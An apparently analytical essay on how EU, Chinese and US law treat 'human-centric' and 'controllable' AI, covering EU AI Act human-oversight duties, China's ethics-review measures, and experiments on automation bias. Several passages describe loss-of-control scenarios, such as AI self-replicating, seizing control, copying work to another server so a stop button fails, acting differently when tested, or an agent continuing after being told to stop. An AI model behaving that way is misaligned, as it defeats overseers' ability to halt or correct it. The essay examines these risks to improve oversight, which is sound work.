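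In both cases the judges had an operative provision to interpret. Suppose a rejected job applicant complains that the employee supervising a hiring system approves 300 rankings an hour. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee such a system "effectively", and the applicant's lawyer could use Article 1 and recital 27 to argue for a demanding reading of that word. The provider's lawyer could reply that the same sentence of Article 1 also lists the internal market and innovation among the Act's aims. Now suppose the complaint is about a film recommender that keeps people watching until three in the morning. "Human-centric" may fairly describe what is missing, but unless one of the Act's bans or another law applies, there is no duty that the term could help a court interpret.

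### "People" in the Chinese texts

The English term "people-centered" is used for two Chinese phrases with different meanings. China's 2021 Ethical Norms use 以人为本, in which 人 means a human being, or human beings in general. Chinese leaders also use a newer slogan, 以人民为中心, which translators usually render the same way, but 人民 means the people as a political body, whose interests the Communist Party claims to represent.

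The Norms use the first phrase, so the clause's wording refers to human beings, but the priority it gives to the public interest and its call for better livelihoods suggest that it means the public as a whole. Other clauses cover individuals, for example on privacy. The reference to national or regional ethics brings in social order less directly.

China has kept the phrase in later non-binding texts. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 calls for "people-centered" AI that increases the well-being of humanity, with a secure society and respect for humanity's rights and interests as preconditions. National rules that bind companies tend to use other words. The Data Security Law of 2021 requires data processing to benefit 人民福祉, the well-being of "the people" in the political sense, and to conform to social morality. The 2023 measures on ethics review, which cover AI research,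 refer to 人类福祉, the well-being of humankind.

Rules that do not depend on the phrase give more specific protection. China's 2022 provisions on recommendation algorithms require companies to give users a convenient way to switch off personalised recommendations. Companies that dispatch workers by algorithm, such as food delivery platforms, must also protect those workers' pay and rest. The same provisions forbid using the algorithms to disrupt economic and social order. An outsider can check whether an app has the switch, but only the authorities can say what counts as disrupting social order.

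### The United States

"Human-centric" has no real counterpart in binding American AI law. The closest federal wording may be in President Trump's January 2025 executive order on American leadership in AI, which lists "human flourishing" as one reason for keeping the country dominant in AI. The order directs federal agencies and includes the usual clause that it creates no rights enforceable in court. President Biden's 2021 order on public services defined "human-centered design" as a problem-solving method that puts the people who use or are affected by a service at the centre. Officials were to use this method for tax forms and passport renewals as much as for software.

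As in China, the US duties closest to the idea of human-centric AI do not use the term. In April 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to provide human oversight and a way to appeal when they use AI for decisions with serious effects on people. Someone who loses a benefit can find out fairly quickly whether they can appeal.

### Does the word do any work?

Critics doubt that it does, though for different reasons. Costa (2024), in *Building on the EU's unique strategy for Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, extends Mittelstadt's argument about hidden disagreement to the EU's own vocabulary and worries that ethics could lose influence if it stays mostly in non-binding texts. Krištofík points out that the legislators use "human-centric" in Article 1 without defining it, but his main objection is that the idea sets humans against machines and includes nature only as part of the "human ecosystem".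 He would extend protection to the environment and other non-human actors. That might be better philosophy, but it would give judges even more interests to weigh without adding guidance on how to weigh them.

Krištofík still considers "human-centric" important for interpreting the Act, and the Court's past treatment of recitals gives him some support. A stronger defence relies on fundamental rights. Mantelero (2025), in *The AI Act*, agrees that AI principles are often vague and not at the core of the Act, and argues that assessing AI's effects on fundamental rights should be the way to make it human-centred.

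Parliament wanted everyone who deploys a high-risk system to carry out such an assessment. The Council's position had not included this requirement, but the Council presidency concluded that a deal was impossible without some version of it. The presidency proposed one that would be "relatively light and easy to comply with", limited to public bodies and private providers of services of general interest. Article 27 of the Act largely follows that proposal and adds companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. All of these deployers must identify the groups their system is likely to affect and the specific harms it might cause them, and state what they will do if those harms occur.

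Article 27 makes the idea more precise in one respect, because the deployer has to name the people affected. But it sets no limit on how much harm is acceptable, and the Act's list of fines omits it, so penalties are left to the member states. Mantelero wants a proper method that combines expert judgement with the participation of the people affected, and warns against leaving the matter to standards bodies with little experience of fundamental rights. As the article stands, a city that buys high-risk software to check benefit claims must record that the software may wrongly flag single parents, explain how staff will handle their complaints, and notify the authority, after which it may start using the software.

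## Controllable in Chinese law

Chinese regulators have given more weight to "controllable" than to "people-centered". Since spring 2026, the committees that review the ethics of AI projects in China have had to consider whether a system is kekong (可控), the usual Chinese word for "controllable", and they can refuse a project on that ground. Officials applied the word to other things long before AI, and they still do.

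### Control by whom, and over what

In cybersecurity policy, kekong mostly means national control, in that China can rely on a technology without being vulnerable to foreign suppliers. A Chinese-made chip is controllable in this sense even if it runs a model that nobody can stop. In 2014 the banking regulator told banks to raise their share of "secure and controllable" (安全可控) information technology to at least 75% by 2019. The National Security Law of 2015 made secure and controllable technology a goal for core network technology and critical infrastructure. AI policy has adopted this meaning. 杨 (2026), in *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么*, an article for a Communist Party journal, calls for AI that is 自主可控, roughly "self-reliant and controllable", and regrets China's dependence on others for high-end training chips.

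Officials also want state supervision of what online services show people, though the rules rarely use the word kekong for this. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, a law firm's overview (解, 任 and 周, 2026), explains that companies must file their algorithms with the authorities if their recommendation algorithms or AI-generated media could sway public opinion or mobilise people. The rules on recommendation took effect in 2022 and those on generated media ("deep synthesis") in 2023. Article 7 of the deep synthesis rules does use the word, requiring "secure and controllable" technical safeguards in the same sentence as user registration and checks on published information, so the company has to be able to keep its service's output within the law.

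The ethics documents introduced human control, meaning that people can halt or correct the system itself. The 2019 principles kept the National Security Law's four-character phrase 安全可控 as a heading, but the text under it concerned the properties of AI systems. The 2021 Norms changed the phrase to 可控可信 ("controllable and trustworthy"). The science ministry's (科技部) announcement, *《新一代人工智能伦理规范》发布* (2021), lists this as one of six basic requirements.

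The word then appeared in the general rules on reviewing research ethics, which have applied since December 2023. Article 15 requires algorithms, models and systems to comply with principles that include "reliability" and "controllability", in CSET's translation, *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2025). The ministries didn't define either term, so each committee had to decide what to look for.

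### The AI Safety Governance Framework

The fullest Chinese account of human control is in TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), a non-binding technical document. TC260 is the national standards committee for cybersecurity and works under the Cyberspace Administration. The framework also covers national control, with a warning that "certain countries" may cut off supplies of chips, software and tools, and state supervision, with a concern for "ideological security". Its ethical risks include the possibility that AI will acquire resources on its own, replicate itself, become self-aware and attempt "to seize control from humans". Safety researchers would recognise most of this scenario, although a system doesn't need to be self-aware to resist being switched off.

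The proposed remedy is much weaker than the warning. A table at the end matches every risk to technical countermeasures but lists only one for uncontrollable AI, which is to give systems in key sectors, such as government and critical infrastructure, efficient emergency controls. This would probably not cover a model that copied itself out of a company's research laboratory. The advice to organisations in those sectors is more practical. They should keep AI under human authorisation, audit its controllability regularly, and be able to switch quickly to manual methods after an accident.

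TC260 revised the document in September 2025. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment analysis, reports that a new appendix on trustworthy AI begins with human control. People are to make the final decision at critical stages, and developers should consider "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. This is an improvement because a tester can trip a circuit breaker while the system is working and see what stops.

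Version 2.0 is still only guidance. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, a commentary that includes a translation of the official announcement, compares it to an instruction manual and the first version to a declaration. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn it into binding standards much faster than the United States would with NIST's framework. Ten days after version 2.0 was published, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a standard for grading AI risks by a system's level of intelligence, its application and its scale. The standard would help identify which systems need strict controls, but testers would still need a way to check whether those controls work.

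### From the draft to the final measures

The binding text came from another part of the government. In August 2025 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and other bodies published draft measures on ethics review for AI. CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2026) translates the draft into English. The final version, still labelled "trial", is dated 20 March 2026 and became public on 3 April. The Chinese Academy of Sciences newsletter *清风物语* (2026) reprints the final text in Chinese, and Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* translates it into English, including the annex. Neither the draft nor the final text refers to the Framework.

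| Provision | Draft, August 2025 | Final, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Article 3, principles | AI must be controllable and trustworthy; accountability is a separate principle | Same words on control; accountability is no longer among the principles |
| Article 12, application | Risk assessment covers intended use, misuse and abuse | Risk assessment covers expected use; applicants add monitoring and early-warning measures |
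| Article 15, reliability | Robust design lets the system withstand open environments, extreme conditions and interference | Committee considers whether the system's robustness is assured in such conditions |
| Article 15, human intervention | End users can control, guide and intervene in basic operations | Committee considers whether users can do so |
| Article 15, emergencies | Timely remedies are possible in an emergency | Plans exist for continuous monitoring and for emergencies |
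| Article 15, records | Logs make it possible to pinpoint the faulty stage and the responsible party | Logs contain enough information to trace the whole chain |

The change on emergencies matters most. The draft required someone to be able to fix the problem, while the final text requires only that the developer have a plan, which might not work. A strict committee could still ask for more, because the 2023 rules require emergency plans to be "scientific, appropriate, and operational" and continue to apply to anything the AI measures don't cover. The draft repeated that requirement, but the final text omits it.

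Dropping misuse and abuse from the application also narrows what developers have to think about. For example, the risk assessment for an agent that books business travel need not cover the agent moving money between the customer's accounts, because that is not an expected use. Yet a reviewer would most want to know whether anyone could stop the agent in that situation.

The text has also weakened since 2021. The Norms included a power to end or suspend an AI system's operation at any time, whereas Article 15 of the measures has only "control, guide and intervene". Intervening may well include stopping the system, but the article doesn't mention it. The Chinese sentence is also ambiguous. Both translations refer to control over a system's "basic operation" or "basic operations", but it could mean that users must have the basic operations they need to control the system. A pause button would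 probably satisfy either reading.

### How a review works

The measures cover AI research and development in China that may pose ethical risks to human dignity, public order, life and health, the environment or sustainable development. Article 9 refers back to the 2023 rules, which require an organisation working on AI to have an ethics committee if its research touches ethically sensitive areas. This is narrower than Geopolitechs' commentary, which says that every university, research institution and company developing AI must set one up. An organisation without a committee, or with one that isn't up to the task, can hire an official service centre instead.

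A committee has at least seven members, some of them from outside the organisation, and must include expertise in AI technology, its applications, ethics and law. The organisation pays for the committee but must protect its independence. The head of a project submits a plan describing the algorithms, data, tests and intended users, along with the risk assessment and a written promise to follow the rules. At least five members then meet to consider six matters: human well-being, fairness, controllability and trustworthiness, transparency and explainability, traceable responsibility, and privacy.

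The committee normally has 30 days from accepting the application to approve the project, require changes and a fresh review, or refuse it. Approval requires the votes of two-thirds of the members present. An applicant who disagrees has three working days to appeal, and if the appeal is well founded, the committee decides again within seven. Two members can review a project whose risks are no greater than those of daily life. In a public emergency, the review should take no more than 72 hours.

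Some projects need a second review by outside experts, which a ministry or provincial government organises. The annex lists three kinds:

- systems that merge people and machines and strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health
- algorithms and applications that can mobilise public opinion or steer social consciousness
- highly autonomous decision-making systems for situations involving risks to safety or personal health

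The outside panel has at least five specialists in the field, plus experts in areas such as ethics and law, and nobody from the original committee may sit on it. It checks whether the first opinion was lawful and reasonable, and two-thirds of the panel must agree. In the final version, the ministries also barred service centres from doing both reviews of the same project. But Article 26 lets a project skip the second review if regulators already check its ethics under the rules on deep synthesis, recommendation algorithms or generative AI, which could exempt many consumer chatbots.

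Committees follow up on approved projects, generally at least once a year, or every six months for those on the list. They may suspend or end a project. Organisations must register their committees and listed projects on a national platform and file annual reports.

The ministries issued the measures as a numbered notice, and under China's Administrative Penalty Law a notice cannot create penalties, so Article 32 refers to those in other laws. The draft named only the Law on Progress of Science and Technology, which lets authorities order corrections, recover public funds and, in serious cases, temporarily bar offenders from publicly funded research. The final version adds the laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. These carry substantial fines, but only for breaches of their own provisions. A company whose agent ignored a stop command would be fined only if it had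 also broken one of these laws, for example by neglecting its network security.

The breaches listed in the 2023 rules are mostly procedural, such as forging documents, starting without approval, or going beyond what the committee approved. The rules also have a catch-all for other violations, but a company that honestly followed the procedure and still built a system nobody could stop might not have broken any rule.

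### What a reviewer would have to see

To satisfy Article 15, the developer of an AI system that adjusts insulin doses on a hospital ward could show that the system copes with faulty sensor readings, that nurses can change or pause a dose on a screen, and that there are written plans for monitoring and emergencies. A committee could approve the system on this evidence without seeing anyone stop it.

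The committee would need trials before it could find the system controllable in the sense safety researchers use. Nurses would press "stop" halfway through a dose, many times and without warning, including when stopping made the system miss its blood sugar target. The testers would check whether the pump had halted, whether any background process was still sending commands, and whether the system behaved differently when it had signs that it was being tested. They would also have to examine how the robustness requirement affects human control, because developers must make systems withstand interference, and a badly designed system might treat a nurse's repeated commands as interference.

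The measures contain no such test and do not refer to a standard that does. Under Article 4 the state is to build up a system of ethics standards, and in May 2026 the ministry began a pilot programme. Its tasks include turning the experience of reviews into technical standards, according to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026). That work is technically difficult. 中国信通院's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a report by a state research academy, describes AI safety testing as increasingly difficult and defences as still exploratory. Until there is a standard, two committees could review the same insulin system in good faith and reach opposite conclusions.

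### Enforcement so far

There appears to be no public record of a committee refusing a project under the measures, or of an authority punishing a company for breaking them. It is still early, and in August 2026 the ministry was still organising trial reviews in several cities (姜, 2026, *工信部：正在组织多个城市开展人工智能伦理审查*). But a record may not appear even with time, because the measures require organisations to report to the national platform but don't require anyone to publish the decisions. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether committees are rejecting dangerous projects or approving everything. "Controllable" is formally binding, but its practical meaning remains unknown.

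Outsiders can see only that companies are setting up committees. The social networking company Soul App announced an AI ethics and governance committee in June 2026, according to 澎湃新闻's *AI生态公司Soul App成立人工智能伦理与治理委员会，推动负责任的创新* (2026). Edelman found that American judges accepted this kind of structure as a sign of compliance, whether or not it worked. In 张's *AI与伦理* (2026), a collection of interviews about medical AI, the ethicist Liu Junrong says that committees vary in their ability to carry out reviews and that those without the right specialists should at least hire consultants. Committees that struggle to review brain implants are unlikely to review autonomous agents any better.

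### Loss of control and political control

Observers disagree about whether Chinese officials really worry about AI escaping human direction, but there is a fair amount of evidence that some do. Hong Yanqing, a law professor quoted by Sheehan and Singer, considers the attention to extreme risks one of the most important changes in Framework 2.0. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory said on the Cyberspace Administration's website that the aim had moved from preventing risks to keeping technology under human control, which he called a "major leap" (China Daily's translation). In *从二阶防控到四阶规避*, a paper from the Communist Party's training school, 翁 (2025) uses Chernobyl as a metaphor for an AI disaster and calls for safety thresholds, worst-case planning and redundancy.

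Sheehan and Singer think the Framework's main audience is domestic. The Cyberspace Administration released version 2.0 during China's annual cybersecurity week, a domestic event. The Framework could also be read as diplomacy, since it has an official English version and cites China's Global AI Governance Initiative, and version 2.0 came out the week before the UN General Assembly met.

The case for a political reading rests on the binding rules. Sheehan and Singer themselves say that control over politically sensitive content has been the core driver of these rules, and they don't expect that to change. CSET's note on the draft measures says the committees' task is to confirm that technology does not endanger lives or "undermine the Communist Party-led social order". Also, not all Party writers fear runaway AI. 杨 considers panic about machines replacing humans a misunderstanding and sees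 AI as a tool that extends human abilities and the will of society.

These readings are partly compatible, because an AI system that escaped human control would escape the Party's control too. Some of the binding rules have other purposes. Geopolitechs reports that audits of ride-hailing and food-delivery platforms now require that people can override the algorithms, to protect workers from exploitation.

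Two imaginary products show where the priorities differ. The first is a chatbot that stops whenever anyone tells it to but discusses Chinese politics freely. Under the 2023 measures on generative AI, its developer has to file its algorithm and pass a security assessment before offering it to the public. The second is a programming agent that a company builds for its own engineers. It never mentions politics but sometimes keeps working after its user tells it to stop. The main check on it may be the company's own ethics committee, and a second review is required only if the agent fits one of the three categories in the annex.

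A general-purpose agent might fit the last category on the list. The category's word for "safety", 安全, also means "security", so officials could decide that an agent with access to a company's servers counts as a highly autonomous system in a risky situation. The ministries can also amend the list. Naming general-purpose agents in it would be the simplest way to bring Framework 2.0's circuit breakers to the attention of reviewers who don't work for the developer.

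## Human oversight in the EU's high-risk rules

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that the people who oversee a high-risk AI system be able to interrupt it. China's ethics review measures don't mention stopping a system. The European Commission gives exam scoring, CV sorting, credit scoring and robot-assisted surgery as examples of high-risk uses. Article 14 sets out what the company supplying the system must do to make oversight possible, and Article 26 sets out what the organisation using it must do. None of these duties applies yet. The EU postponed them in July 2026, partly because the technical standards meant to explain them were late.

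### From the guideline to the article

The EU's 2019 ethics guidelines listed "human agency and oversight" first among their seven requirements. The expert group used "agency" to mean that people should understand an AI system well enough to make their own decisions about it and, where possible, to challenge it. It described three forms of oversight, with a human in, on or above the loop, and added that systems need more testing and stricter governance when people can oversee them less. In a checklist at the end, the group asked developers whether they had a stop button or another way to abort an operation safely, and whether they had guarded against overreliance on the system.

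In its 2021 proposal, the Commission turned both of those checklist questions into parts of Article 14. It left out the three arrangements, so the article doesn't settle whether a person must approve each decision or only watch the system run. The article also omits the trade-off between oversight and testing, and most of the "agency" half. A pupil whose exam was marked by software cannot use Article 14 to demand that a teacher look at the paper, and depends instead on whoever is overseeing the software.

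### What the provider has to build

The European Commission's *Article 14*, a consolidated text from July 2026, begins by requiring providers to design high-risk systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use. The oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse.

The oversight measures must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of use. The provider can build them into the product where technically feasible, specify measures for the deployer (the organisation using the system) to carry out, or do both. A company selling exam-marking software could program it to hold back any mark far below a pupil's earlier results. It could instead write in the manual that an examiner should re-mark one paper in twenty, which costs the company almost nothing and leaves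 the work to the exam board.

Paragraph 4 lists what the overseers must be enabled to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- properly understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor its operation
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
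- intervene in its operation, or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

An inspector can test the last two abilities, for example by changing a mark and checking that the new one reaches the pupil's record, or by pressing "stop" halfway through a batch and checking that no half-marked papers go out. The first three depend on what the overseer knows and thinks, which is harder to inspect. The item on automation bias is the weakest, because an examiner can be aware of the bias and still approve wrong marks. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier, 2025) also points out that the duty falls on the provider, although much of the bias comes from the deployer's working conditions.

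A stricter rule applies to remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. However, where EU or national lawmakers consider this requirement disproportionate, they can waive it for police, migration, border control and asylum authorities, which are among the most likely users of such systems.

The stop requirement comes fairly close to what safety researchers mean by "controllable". If an AI agent had copied its remaining work to another server, pressing the stop button would not stop the system, and the provider would have trouble showing compliance. But Article 14 doesn't require anyone to test for such behaviour. The high-risk rules come closest to corrigibility in recital 73, which is not binding. It says that oversight measures should guarantee, "where appropriate", that the system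 has built-in constraints it cannot override and that it responds to its operator. Article 14 also covers only the listed uses and certain regulated products. A programming agent a company uses to write its own software would normally fall outside it, though the underlying model may be subject to the separate rules for general-purpose models.

### From "fully understand" to "properly understand"

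The structure of Article 14 hardly changed between the proposal and the final Act, but some of the wording did.

| Subject | Proposal, April 2021 | Final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Overseers "fully understand" the system's capacities and limitations | Overseers "properly understand" the "relevant" capacities and limitations |
| Monitoring | Signs of anomalies can be detected and addressed "as soon as possible" | Monitoring is "in view of" detecting and addressing anomalies |
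| Stopping | A stop button or similar procedure | The procedure must bring the system to a halt in a safe state |
| Biometric matches | At least two people confirm | At least two competent people confirm separately, with possible exemptions for some authorities |
| Choice of overseers | Competence, training and authority appear only in a recital | Deployers must assign people with competence, training, authority and support |

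Probably nobody could have met the "fully understand" standard for a modern AI system. Even the engineers who train a large neural network cannot fully explain its behaviour, let alone an examiner who uses it for three weeks every summer. An authority that took "fully" literally could have kept such systems off the market, but more likely everyone would have interpreted it as requiring less. The Berkman Klein Center's *Translational model for Human Oversight measures* (2021), an early attempt to put the proposal into practice, started its interpretation with engineers being able to describe accurately what the system can and cannot do. This requirement is sensible, but it concerns the engineers' knowledge more than the overseer's.

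Both legislators wanted a lower standard. The Council dropped "fully", and Parliament preferred "sufficiently understand the relevant capacities and limitations". "Properly" makes understanding easier to test because it can be tied to the overseer's task. For example, an examiner properly understands the marking software if she knows that it underrates unusual but correct answers and can pick out the papers where this might have happened. "Relevant" is riskier because the provider initially decides which limitations are relevant, and may not mention one it considers unlikely to matter.

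The change to monitoring has attracted less attention but may do more damage. The proposal required overseers to be able to detect problems and address them as soon as possible. The final text makes detecting and addressing problems a purpose of monitoring and does not mention speed. If a system balances an electricity grid, an overseer who notices a fault after ten minutes may be too late to help.

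The legislators also made the text stricter in places. Parliament had wanted an exception to the stop requirement for cases where human interference would increase the risks or harm the system's performance. Providers could easily have invoked it, since stopping a system nearly always harms its performance. The final Act omits the exception but keeps the "safe state" requirement, which was also in Parliament's version.

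### What the deployer has to do

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties. Deployers must use the system according to its instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must monitor the system and, if they have reason to think that it presents a risk even when used as instructed, tell the provider and the authorities and suspend its use. They must keep any system logs under their control for at least six months. Employers must inform workers before using a high-risk system on them. The 2026 amendments left the duties on instructions and on choosing overseers unchanged, according to the consolidated text reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*.

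"Authority" is the most useful word here because an inspector could check for it in one interview. An examiner who needs a manager's signature to change a mark arguably lacks it. The article is vaguer about time. It lets deployers organise their own resources, so an exam board could give each examiner 40 seconds per paper and argue that this is a staffing decision. A regulator might reply that "necessary support" includes enough time, but nobody knows yet whether a court would agree.

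Splitting the duty also means that oversight can fail even if the provider and the exam board both do their part. If wrong marks get through, the provider can point to the override button and the warning in the manual, and the exam board can point to its trained examiners. The maximum fine for either is the same as for a missing chatbot notice.

### Whether overseers catch errors

Article 14 rests on the assumption that a person with the right tools will notice when the system is wrong. Ben Green questioned this assumption in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), a review of 41 policies from around the world. Some banned fully automated decisions, some required officials to keep their discretion, and some required human input to be "meaningful". Green compared the policies with research on how people use algorithms and concluded that people mostly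 cannot do what the policies require. The policies could also make flawed software look acceptable and leave front-line officials to take the blame. Green proposed requiring agencies to show, before they adopt an algorithm, that their form of oversight works, and to open that evidence to public review.

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, apply the same criticism to the phrase "human in the loop", which they think companies use much as others use "green". They cite a meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred experiments, which found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Adding a human lowered performance when the AI was the stronger partner, but the combination did better than either alone when the human was stronger. Wilson and colleagues conclude that better models may lead to poorer outcomes,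 which goes a little too far, because the same meta-analysis found that people with AI usually did better than people without it. The results do suggest that an overseer contributes less as the system improves, unless the overseer has information the system lacks.

Most of the studies Green reviewed concerned older and simpler algorithms. Experiments published in 2025 come closer to the situations covered by the Act.

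The Commission's Joint Research Centre ran one of the largest studies of human oversight. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI system. Some participants got recommendations from a system that discriminated and others from one designed to be fair. They could disregard or override the recommendations, as the EU's high-risk rules require, but they were equally likely to follow either system, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. In interviews afterwards, participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and the study concluded that overseers need guidance on when to override.

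Qazi and colleagues tested the part about automation bias in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. They recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor worked through six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. Half the doctors received correct advice in every case, and the other half received advice with errors deliberately planted in three cases. Doctors who received only correct advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, while those who received some wrong advice scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The sample is small and comes from one country. Still, the result is a bad sign for a rule that relies on awareness and for the training that Article 26 requires, because these doctors were better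 prepared than many future overseers will be.

The design of the task also affects how well people oversee AI. *Bias in the Loop*, by Beck and colleagues, randomly assigned 2,784 people to different versions of a task that involved checking AI-generated labels. Participants who had to correct the errors they flagged engaged less and accepted more wrong suggestions, presumably because flagging an error meant extra work. Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than demographic characteristics did, and sceptics caught more errors. The first finding is relevant to the "human-machine interface tools" in Article 14's opening paragraph, because a provider could easily build an interface that makes disagreeing with the system much slower than agreeing with it. The second is relevant to the deployer's choice of overseers, since someone enthusiastic about the software may be the wrong person to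 oversee it.

Some evidence also favours oversight. In *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?*, Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed a field experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, covering about 1,900 criminal cases. In randomly selected cases, the judge saw an algorithm's assessment of the risk that the defendant would miss court or reoffend. Seeing it did not make the judge's bail decisions more accurate. But replacing the judge with the algorithm would have made them worse, so the freedom to depart from its recommendations was worth keeping. Most people who approve an AI system's output all day have much less to go on than the judge, who had a hearing, a case file and years of practice.

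Together, the experiments give more support for the right to override than for the assumption that people will use it well, and none of them tested the stop button.

### How to test for effective oversight

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a choice for authorities between using a checklist, which is cheap but may pass oversight that doesn't work, and testing oversight in practice, which is expensive and has to be repeated when the context changes. The paper treats awareness of automation bias and a proper understanding of the system as parts of effective oversight, and it is hard to see how a checklist could establish either.

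One could test the exam-marking software by slipping 50 wrongly marked papers into a batch of 1,000 and counting how many the examiners catch under normal time pressure. If they catch 45, the oversight is having an effect, but if they catch only four, the software cannot be effectively overseen, even if its override button works and every examiner has a training certificate. The test should also count how many correct marks the examiners change, since they could catch every planted error by rejecting everything. Article 14 sets no threshold for either number.

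### Who fills in the details

The Act leaves most of the detail on human oversight to technical standards. CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards organisations, set up a joint committee on AI called JTC 21 in June 2021, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. In May 2023 the Commission asked them for standards on ten subjects, including human oversight. Providers that follow a finished standard are presumed to comply only with the requirements it covers, and only once the Commission has published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

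Providers may comply without following a standard, but few will want to. For most of the listed uses, the provider assesses its own system before selling it, so a standard becomes the checklist for that assessment. An authority that disagrees with the result has to overcome the presumption that a system meeting the standard complies with the law.

The work has gone slowly. The committee missed the original deadline of April 2025 and a second one that August, according to the European Parliament's research service. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC allowed the most delayed drafts to skip the usual final vote if they passed an earlier one. The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports that the draft on quality management still failed its first vote in January 2026 and drew 1,288 comments. It has since passed, and by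 October it was the only requested standard to have been published.

Mélanie Gornet doubts that the standards will make the Act's requirements much clearer. For the doctoral thesis *From trustworthy AI to technical standards* (2025), Gornet analysed 436 AI ethics charters and interviewed members of JTC 21, and found that standards contain value choices even when they look technical. Somebody has to decide, for instance, how many errors an overseer may miss. The standards bodies avoid such choices by keeping their texts general, and so they "loop back to ethics charters". If that happens with human oversight, the principle will still be about as vague after a statute and a standard as it was in the 2019 guidelines.

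Gornet attributes the problem partly to who helps write the standards. Large multinational companies are over-represented and can send teams, while academics and civil society groups struggle to find the time and money to take part. Engineers used to specifying plugs and file formats are also unsure how to handle fundamental rights. Using a single set of standards for every sector makes the problem worse, because a number that suits exam marking would be absurd for surgery. Gornet favours separate standards for particular uses.

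People involved in standardisation describe the work differently. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* presents standards as a way to turn legal requirements into concrete processes and workflows. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) defends the shortened procedure as exceptional and temporary, and as a way to ensure the content meets European needs. The newsletter's editors, who work with a group inside JTC 21 that tries to broaden participation, note that the draft on risk management covers fundamental rights and the needs of vulnerable people. This is a better answer to the charge that the committee ignores values than to the charge that it avoids choosing between them.

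The draft on human oversight is the best evidence so far. The committee originally combined the subject with logging and transparency, then gave it its own document. DIN, Germany's standards institute, published its edition, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), in August. The document has clauses on reaction times, overloaded overseers, and cases where nobody could intervene in real time. It distinguishes between continuous monitoring, intervention after an alert, and review after the fact. It sets functional requirements for disregarding, overriding and reversing an output and for reaching a safe state, and includes a clause on testing for automation bias.

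This is much more specific than an ethics charter, and more specific than Article 14. The clause on reaction times could restore some of what the legislators lost when they dropped "as soon as possible". The clause on testing for automation bias could turn a duty about awareness into one about behaviour, depending on the pass mark. If providers may set their own pass mark, Gornet will have been right about the most important part.

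In principle, the public can comment on such drafts. DIN held its enquiry from 7 August to 7 October 2026, but a copy of the draft cost at least €105.20. In November the European Ombudsman called on the Commission to make the process more open (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The Ombudsman had earlier reminded the Commission that it must check whether a standard satisfies the law's requirements before publishing the reference. The Commission could therefore refuse a human oversight standard that only restates Article 14.

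Until a standard is ready, national authorities have to improvise. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, published its *Human oversight guideline* (2025) as interim advice and plans to update it as the standards develop. Companies are also affected by the lack of AI-specific standards. In *Trust and Transparency in AI*, McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 professionals in Ireland and the UK, and 11 raised it as a problem.

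### The postponement

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026 to the uses listed in the Act, and a year later to AI in regulated products such as medical devices, machinery and toys. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026, nine days before the first original deadline.

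The legislators said they delayed the rules mainly because the standards, the national authorities and the bodies that assess products were not ready on time, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. They maintained that the delay would not reduce the level of protection. The wording of Article 14 is unchanged, but the people whom these systems rank and score will not have its protection for 16 months.

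The Commission had proposed that the rules apply six or twelve months after it confirmed that standards and other tools were available, and no later than December 2027 or August 2028. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a law firm's summary, reports that Parliament and the Council both rejected this in favour of fixed dates. Companies can plan around a fixed date, and late standards can no longer delay the law. But the duties will apply in December 2027 even if the human oversight standard isn't finished, and providers would then have to work out what "effectively" means on their own.

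Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the EU has only given itself more time. Someone who thinks the Act demands too little could make the same complaint about the delay, because it did not clarify any of the wording of Article 14.

The Omnibus weakened a related duty on AI literacy in Article 4. Companies now only have to take measures to support the development of their staff's AI literacy, so they can comply even if staff learn little. The stricter training requirement for overseers in Article 26 remains, but it will start later.

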